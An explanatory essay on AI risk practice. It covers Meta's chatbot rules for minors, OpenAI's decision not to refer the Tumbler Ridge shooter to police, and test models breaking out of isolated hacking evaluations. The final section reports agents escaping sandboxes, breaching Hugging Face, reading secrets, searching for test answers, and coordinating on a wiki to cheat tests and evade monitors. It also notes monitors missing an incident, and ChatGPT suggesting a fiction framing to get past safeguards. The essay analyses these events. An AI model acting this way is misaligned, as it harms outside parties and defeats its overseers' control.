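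In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. He did not think it "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". The users would be adults and no child would take part in the conversation, so a team that counted only harm to users could have missed the problem.

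Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted the products to be known for that, and he expected a backlash. Like the safety staff, he wanted more caution, but part of his concern was Meta's reputation, which the company could in principle protect through better publicity without making any child safer.

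Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg seems to have worried more about restricting the chatbots too much. According to a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, he wanted the company to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship", and to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. But an employee also said that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. He agreed with Sinha and Davis on the last point.

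The clearest disagreement was about parental controls. One employee wrote in March 2024 that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. If this is accurate, safety staff escalated their concern and got their answer from the group whose product they wanted to restrict.

The messages should be read with some caution because the filing contained nothing Zuckerberg wrote, so his views come from colleagues' summaries. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and pointed out that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg asking for some limits. Still, the messages are good evidence of what Sinha, Davis and Clegg thought, because all three were writing to colleagues before there was a scandal to explain.

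### Investigations, court orders and later changes

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on August 15, 2025, within days of the Reuters report, and demanded documents, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces investigation over AI bots talking to kids inappropriately*. Senator Ed Markey urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, he noted that the company officially barred children from its platforms but had written rules about how chatbots should talk to them. Meta did need some rule for children, because some lie about their age, but the one it chose was very permissive.

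Meta soon made interim changes that blocked chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, as described in The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Banning whole topics is simpler than judging each reply, but it may turn away a teenager who wants help. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

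Parents later gained some of the oversight that staff had asked for in 2024. Hutchinson's *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta introduced alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI. By October parents could also see the topics of a child's chats, though not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). A list of topics can reveal a pattern that no single reply would, if someone looks at it. An alert concerns one child, so it is closer to a trust-and-safety decision about an individual user than to a content rule.

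The New Mexico case went to trial in February 2026. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 in the state who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it had they known. The total therefore depended on how many children Meta had misled, regardless of how many harmful messages each had seen.

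After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance. ABC News put the additional penalty at $567 million and reported that Meta would appeal (*New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Chatbots feature in only one of the judge's 79 findings of fact, but he was scathing about Meta's defence. He wrote that the company had argued at length that teenagers evade its safety tools, and then expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended. He considered such misuse reasonably foreseeable.

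The judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in the state. Adults there may not use a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. This standard is stricter than the old rulebook because it applies to an interaction, which may build up over many replies, and because Meta has to prevent the result as well as forbid it. The order does not define "romantic", so Meta will presumably have to write examples for its raters again. It also does not protect an impaired adult who falls in love with an adult chatbot.

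The largest payment came later that month. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion over claims that its social media platforms are addictive and dangerous to children, as reported in News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The claims were mainly about how months and years of using the platforms affect children. The sum shows how much cumulative harm can cost a company, though it should not be attributed to the chatbot rules.

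### Published rules at other companies

OpenAI's Model Spec covers general patterns of behaviour, such as sycophancy, as well as forbidden content. Anthropic tests whether Claude follows the company's usage policy over long conversations. Both approaches come closer to addressing cumulative harm than judging a single reply does. OpenAI also added rules for teenagers in 2025 after facing criticism of its own, including a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

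The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta because it uses other companies' public principles but Meta's confidential instructions. According to Stone, Meta's general policies also prohibited sexualizing children, and anyone who read only those would have thought the company strict. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably also give their raters detailed examples, some of which might also be surprising. Willison called Meta's rules "grim" but found it frustrating that such documents stay secret, since they are some of the best evidence of how a company expects its chatbots to behave.

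## Trust and safety: OpenAI's decision not to call police about a user

Meta's content standards covered what its chatbots could write. Trust-and-safety teams also have to judge a chatbot's users and decide what to do about them. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge.

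### From a rule to a police referral

A trust-and-safety team's definition of risk usually starts with a rule that a user might break. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit threats, harassment, terrorism and weapons development, among other things. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, describes how the company enforces its rules on violence. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. When a system flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer examines it in context and looks for patterns over time.

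The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account and tries to stop the same person from opening another. Users can appeal. If a case suggests serious harm outside ChatGPT, staff investigate further and assess the level of risk using structured criteria that the company has not published. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

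OpenAI also has milder options. ChatGPT can refuse a request or suggest a helpline, and OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager who seems to be in acute distress. In October 2026, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with someone fixated on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if this happens repeatedly, which is something like a formal warning short of a ban.

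### How many users are at risk

Reviewers decide about one user at a time. To learn how big a problem is, a trust-and-safety team estimates its prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which it appears. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of crisis. Platformer noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even very small percentages meant a great many people.

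| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and indirect signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

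Rare problems are hard to detect without also flagging many harmless users. OpenAI compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The problem is worse for mass violence, which is presumably much rarer. As an invented example, suppose one in a million of 800 million users is planning an attack. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would produce 720 correct flags and about 80,000 false ones. If reviewers recognized 90% of the flagged users who were planning attacks and cleared 99% of the others, they would be left with 648 people planning attacks and about 800 harmless people.

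Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of OpenAI reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 estimates for its figure of more than a million weekly users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Those estimates do not cover people who might attack somebody else, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable estimate for that group.

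On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to an arrest. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has not committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

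Reports about child sexual abuse are far more common than referrals about violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with roughly two violence referrals a day in the third quarter. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. That material is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a reviewer who reports a possible attacker has to predict what that person will do.

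OpenAI's older transparency reports count requests that governments send to the company, so they would not include a decision against contacting the police. The *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025, for example, lists ten emergency requests, one of which led OpenAI to disclose data.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some of them thought she might commit real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

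Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return did not catch her.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. At least 25 people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. It found her second account only after her name became public, and gave that to the police as well.

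Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She said reviewers had considered whether the account broke the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. From what they could see in June, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since changed its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today.

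### What the referral test requires

A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". This test excludes risks that are not credible or imminent, harm that is minor or not physical, and harm only to the user.

"Credible" means, roughly, that a reviewer believes the user is serious and able to act. This is hard to judge from text because people also use ChatGPT to write crime novels and to vent. Nearly everyone who asks for help with a violent story presumably just wants a story, but a fictional setting is still weak evidence of innocence. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional or hypothetical.

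"Imminent" limits how far off the harm can be, though OpenAI has not published a limit in days or weeks. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it was probably not imminent in June 2025 in the ordinary sense of the word. Reviewers could have applied the test correctly and still not told the police. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call, but it works badly for someone whose intentions develop over several months.

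The phrase "serious physical harm" sets a minimum severity but gives no extra weight to anything worse. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it makes no distinction between a small chance of one broken arm and an equal chance of a massacre. "To others" excludes suicide, which OpenAI handles in other ways, such as Trusted Contact, an optional feature introduced in May 2026 that connects adults at risk with someone they have chosen.

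A referral requires all of these conditions, so doubt about any one of them can prevent it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, but in this case it was in doubt and did not call the police. O'Leary's phrase "credible and imminent planning" is also narrower than the spokeswoman's wording, since a person can be a risk to others without having made a plan. OpenAI's later explanation of its changes suggests that reviewers had previously looked for a target, a means and a time.

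A ban requires much less:

| | Ban | Police referral |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer decides | Whether the user broke a rule | Whether the user may soon hurt someone |
| Where the evidence is | Mostly in the conversation | Partly outside it, such as whether the user owns a gun |
| Cost of acting wrongly | A harmless user loses an account, but can appeal | Police may question, search or detain a harmless person |
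| Cost of wrongly doing nothing | A dangerous user keeps a tool that may help them | Police lose a chance to prevent an attack |

A reviewer can therefore ban someone for what they have written and, without contradiction, decline to report them. But once OpenAI has closed the account, it can't see whether the user is becoming more dangerous unless it notices that they have opened a new one. A team that measures risk by violations on its own service may consider the case closed after banning the user.

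The right threshold for a referral depends on the costs of both errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a user will attack someone, $B$ the average harm that a call to the police would prevent if so, and $C$ the harm done by reporting someone who is no danger. Calling the police is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a call would prevent one attack in ten. Then $B$ is 100 times $C$, and the company should call whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 1%. Few people would describe a 1% chance as credible and imminent, so OpenAI's test was much too strict if we assume these invented numbers.

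However, the harms and benefits of calling the police change with the number of calls. In the earlier example, nearly 1% of the accounts that the automated system flagged belonged to real attackers. A threshold of 1% would come close to sending the police all 80,000 flags. Officers could not investigate them properly, which would reduce $B$, and users would learn that a dark joke might lead to a police visit.

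### The dispute over who decided

The parents of a girl who was critically wounded in the shooting sued OpenAI in March 2026 (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). On April 29, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven more lawsuits in a federal court in California, with claims that include negligence, wrongful death and product liability. Thirty students, teachers and others who were at the school sued on September 2, and the British Columbia government is now also suing.

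The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the user "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September complaints also allege that the global affairs team overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane leads that team, which handles public relations and policy. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

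Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public-relations factors played any part.

OpenAI admits much of the story, including that its system flagged the account, that staff considered a referral and decided against one, and that the company missed the second account. It also confirmed the ban after the *Journal*'s report, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). In the spring Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

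No public document shows who made the decision or what the investigators recommended. The *Journal*'s reporting supports the claim that some employees wanted to call the police, but they were a few people out of a dozen and might have been a minority. Kwon's denial is specific about Lehane and reporting lines, and court-ordered disclosure could easily disprove it if it were false. In the statements NPR quoted, however, he did not say who made the decision or deny that investigators had recommended a referral. None of these accounts mentions the safety committees that review OpenAI's launches.

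The plaintiffs say the investigators found a "credible" threat, but the written standard also requires the threat to be imminent. If the investigators did not think it was, a manager could have turned them down because of that standard rather than out of concern for the company's image. Internal messages would probably show which reason applied.

The lawsuits also concern ChatGPT's replies. Plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had found too flattering that spring, played a crucial role in the events (Michigan Public, 2026). If they are right, the company faced a product problem as well as a dangerous user, and a police referral would have dealt only with the user.

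By early December 2026 the courts had not publicly resolved any of this. In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's premier, David Eby, supports the American lawsuits and blamed OpenAI for them, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

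On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret. She ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. According to The Canadian Press, she said a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The logs may help outsiders judge how credible the threat looked, but they will not show what OpenAI staff told one another.

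It is also unclear whether the law required OpenAI to call anyone. In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The privacy argument against easier referral

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist accepts that, in hindsight, referring the user to police would have been better than a ban, but he opposes a legal duty to report more users. He argues that rules about what a chatbot may answer restrict the company's product, whereas a duty to report suspicious users would push companies to monitor what people write in private. The same logic could extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, because technology companies handle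 nearly all of these. If the standard for reporting were too low, harmless people could face police investigations.

Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants the law to require companies to publish their standards for escalation and report each year how often they contact the authorities. If the public found those standards too strict, governments could write uniform ones.

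This is a good argument against lowering the threshold in a hurry, but it is less useful for deciding what should have happened in June 2025. OpenAI was already scanning conversations and employees had read Van Rootselaar's, so most of the intrusion had taken place before anyone discussed the police. Some users object to that monitoring too. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026 by two users who say the company misled them about how private their conversations were.

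Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. He told NPR that only people who make money from the product are looking at the safety systems, and he favours requiring companies to report violent threats. He and Geist both object to a company setting its own standard if outsiders cannot check it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI kept its "imminent and credible" standard but changed what a case needs to meet it. O'Leary wrote that users no longer have to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for a case to qualify, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company says it would report the June 2025 account under these criteria. The attack was then eight months away, so "imminent" must now cover more than it did.

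The instruction to reviewers may also have become firmer. According to Gizmodo's summary of the pre-shooting policy, reviewers who found an imminent threat "can report" the person to the police. The April 2026 version commits the company to notifying the police.

At least some of these changes seem to have come before the attack, because O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI reviewed the accounts it had already banned. If it had reviewed them under the new criteria, it would have reported Van Rootselaar, according to the company. Reviewing old cases would probably take less work than reading new conversations, and it would not require monitoring anyone else.

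O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. Since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and teenagers less practical information about weapons, even when they show no violent intent.

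OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and as evidence it linked to a report about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. Rijo writes that the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but the father denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

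## Security: AI models that broke into outside systems during tests

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer had asked them to, so there was no user for a trust-and-safety team to ban. OpenAI treated the break-in as a security incident and looked for the flaws that had let the models through. But the models had also acted without authorization, and fixing those flaws would not stop them from looking for others. Anthropic found similar break-ins by its own models that month, and later changed its mind about whether they were mainly an operational problem.

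### How security teams score a flaw

Security teams mostly think of harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to compare software flaws, turns those losses into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a flaw's impact depends on

$$1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

where $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The score also rises with how easy the attack is, for example whether it works over the internet and whether it needs a password. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read everything on a server scores 7.5. If they can also alter everything and shut the server down, it scores 9.8. Version 4.0, published in 2023, drops the formula but keeps the three kinds of loss.

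A flaw gets the same basic score on a server that holds lunch menus as on one that holds model weights, unless a team adjusts it. The score also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, so in Kaplan and Garrick's terms it leaves out the probability. Security teams try to make up for this when they decide what to fix first. They usually find more flaws than they can repair, so a flaw scored 7.5 that criminals are already exploiting may come before one scored 9.8 on a machine that no outsider can reach.

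CVSS describes the flaw and leaves out who is attacking. This makes sense when the attacker is a stranger, but less sense when it is the company's own model, which the company can switch off or retrain.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give some idea of how companies separate security flaws from bad model behaviour. When Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it offered to pay for reports of attacks that leaked a user's private data or took harmful actions in their account. It excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and alignment problems, and asked people to report bad content through the products themselves. Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems similarly counts hidden instructions that steal another user's data as a vulnerability, but generally doesn't count a prompt that affects only the person who typed it.

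OpenAI's security bounty, which began in 2023, excluded harmful model replies unless they also exposed a flaw in one of its services. In March 2026 the company added a separate safety bounty for problems such as hijacked agents, and said staff might pass reports between the two. All three companies had in mind an attacker who tricks or abuses a model, but nobody tricked the models that broke into Hugging Face.

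### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The test would have revealed little about the models' hacking ability if they had refused to hack.

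The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gave the dates on which its staff had noticed something wrong:

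| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent taking part in unauthorized messaging, and agents using the internet without permission | Leaders handling a related incident in July did not grasp the significance of the messaging |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
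| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and closed the flaw, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led staff to link the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

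The responders on June 27 already knew that agents were communicating with one another and moving through the network, yet they let the test go on. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. A hacking test is bound to set off some alarms, so they may have considered the alarm explained once they traced it to the test. Staff may also have grown used to such behaviour. In a letter to Altman, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

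Staff took the July 5 discovery more seriously, but they mostly addressed the flaw. They closed it, revoked the agents' credentials and reported it to the software's developer, which is good security practice. The tests then resumed, and within a day agents had found another way onto the internet. The leaders in charge did not know that the agents had been communicating in this way or understand why it mattered, although on-call staff had noticed it eight days earlier.

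OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on July 17 suggests that OpenAI's security staff still thought of their company as a possible victim. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came six days after the break-in ended. But once its staff made the connection, OpenAI published its first account the next day, July 21.

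On August 26 OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says "should have" instead. This is a stronger admission because it implies that staff had enough information to act.

### Whether research counted as lower risk

OpenAI also concluded that its product safeguards would have detected the activity. The filters that catch dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' output, but they would probably also have flagged a model that stayed within the rules, because ExploitGym asks for hacking. A more relevant safeguard is a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. Running models with the software and instructions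 from OpenAI's products could also make them more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test.

OpenAI was most confident about monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. It said its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they were checking for behaviour that staff already knew about. Someone also has to act on an alert, and the test continued after staff received one on June 27.

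OpenAI had a good reason to switch off refusals and filters, since they would have spoiled the test. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor, which can watch a model without making it worse at hacking. The company already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its employees used, but not that of the models in these hacking tests.

Although this looks like evidence that OpenAI treated research as lower risk, the company ran the tests in an isolated environment with network monitoring, which did raise alarms. It seems to have assumed that the isolation would hold, which would have made anything the models did inside harmless. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, called the episode "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

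Anthropic made a similar mistake. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". In April, the company had begun a company-wide effort to improve security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Both companies had large security teams but protected their tests less thoroughly than their products.

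It is less clear that they did so because no release was involved, since convenience and the need for realistic tests could also explain it. But OpenAI repeatedly pointed out that the main model was never meant for release, and that the incident had not affected its customer data or the function or availability of its products. The statement about customer data and products was useful to OpenAI's customers but made no difference to Hugging Face. It describes impact in the usual security terms but applies them to OpenAI's own assets, so a reader who saw only that statement might think little had happened.

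OpenAI has since changed the rule so that it no longer depends on whether the company plans to release the model. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's change of mind

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three break-ins by July 24. It tried to notify the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything.

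All three break-ins happened in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. Claude often said that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. In July Anthropic therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). By the end of August the company described them as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

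In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident, from January. It attributed the models' actions to biased reasoning, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and to recklessness, because they had been willing to cause harm in order to finish a task.

The main evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through a run and changed what it saw. Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, while repeatedly saying it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that this was not a simulation, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results are better evidence than the model's stated beliefs, because a model that truly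 believed it was in a simulation ought to become more careful as evidence to the contrary increases.

The experiments also gave less reason for the cautious optimism Anthropic had expressed about one of July's findings. An internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran parts of that attack, the model continued in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that the attack wasn't allowed.

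Anthropic has not shown that bad training caused all of these incidents. It found no single root cause, and it studied only three of the four incidents in depth. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its scenario, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

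The assessment also gives a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's confidence in its monitors. Anthropic found that one set of new monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the incident as not real. A separate set, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

Misconfiguration is still part of the explanation. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Misconfiguration would be a weaker explanation for an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on August 4. Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet in that case, but the testers had deliberately given it access.

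### What changes with the label

Whether a company calls a break-in a security incident or an alignment incident affects who investigates and what they look for. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what the agents had done to computer systems, and had two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour.

| | Security incident | Alignment incident |
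|---|---|---|
| Main question | How did the model get out? | Why did it try, and why did it carry on? |
| Evidence | Network records, stolen credentials, affected machines | The model's reasoning, and reruns with altered evidence |
| Usual fix | Stronger isolation, tighter access, faster alerts | Changes to training, and new tests of behaviour |
| If investigators use only this label | The model may look for another way out | Other models, or human attackers, may use the same flaw |

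The fixes can overlap. Anthropic's first fixes included live monitoring and clearer instructions about which targets Claude could attack. After the alignment assessment, it also described a new pre-release test that puts a model in a badly configured exercise with no legitimate solution. A team that thought closing the internet connection solved the problem would have had little reason to write that test.

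Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in. Staff found it in August while looking into alignment, as they gathered transcripts for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The label had a clearer effect on disclosure in another OpenAI case. For about two months from mid-May, OpenAI's agents posted on a little-used German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. Outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone can edit the wiki, so the agents could post without breaking in. When the wiki's moderators deleted pages, one agent told the others where to find a backup.

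OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it in early September. It had considered the incident a case of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. By contrast, it had followed a standard security playbook for the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

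This distinction has some merit. Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion and needed to know who was responsible. The wiki's moderators mostly had to clean up, and staff who study model behaviour may have seen another example of behaviour they had already written about. A frontier-safety team, though, could find agents that coordinate in secret for weeks more worrying than a single stolen password.

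The label was also convenient for OpenAI, which was already facing scrutiny over Hugging Face. Nolan writes that, according to Reuters, employees had known about the wiki for weeks and executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial doesn't address the allegation about executives.

The agents' edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and Blumenthal wrote that the researchers' findings suggest the company knew by June. If so, some employees had seen agents coordinating on an outside website before the Hugging Face break-in. Nothing public shows whether they told the people handling the June and July alerts.

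Outside investigators could not settle such questions because OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week around the break-in and gave them only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic's later agreement with METR has more generous terms. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

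### One response process and new disclosure rules

By August OpenAI had accepted that the safety and security categories were part of the problem. It wrote in the technical report that agents' behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

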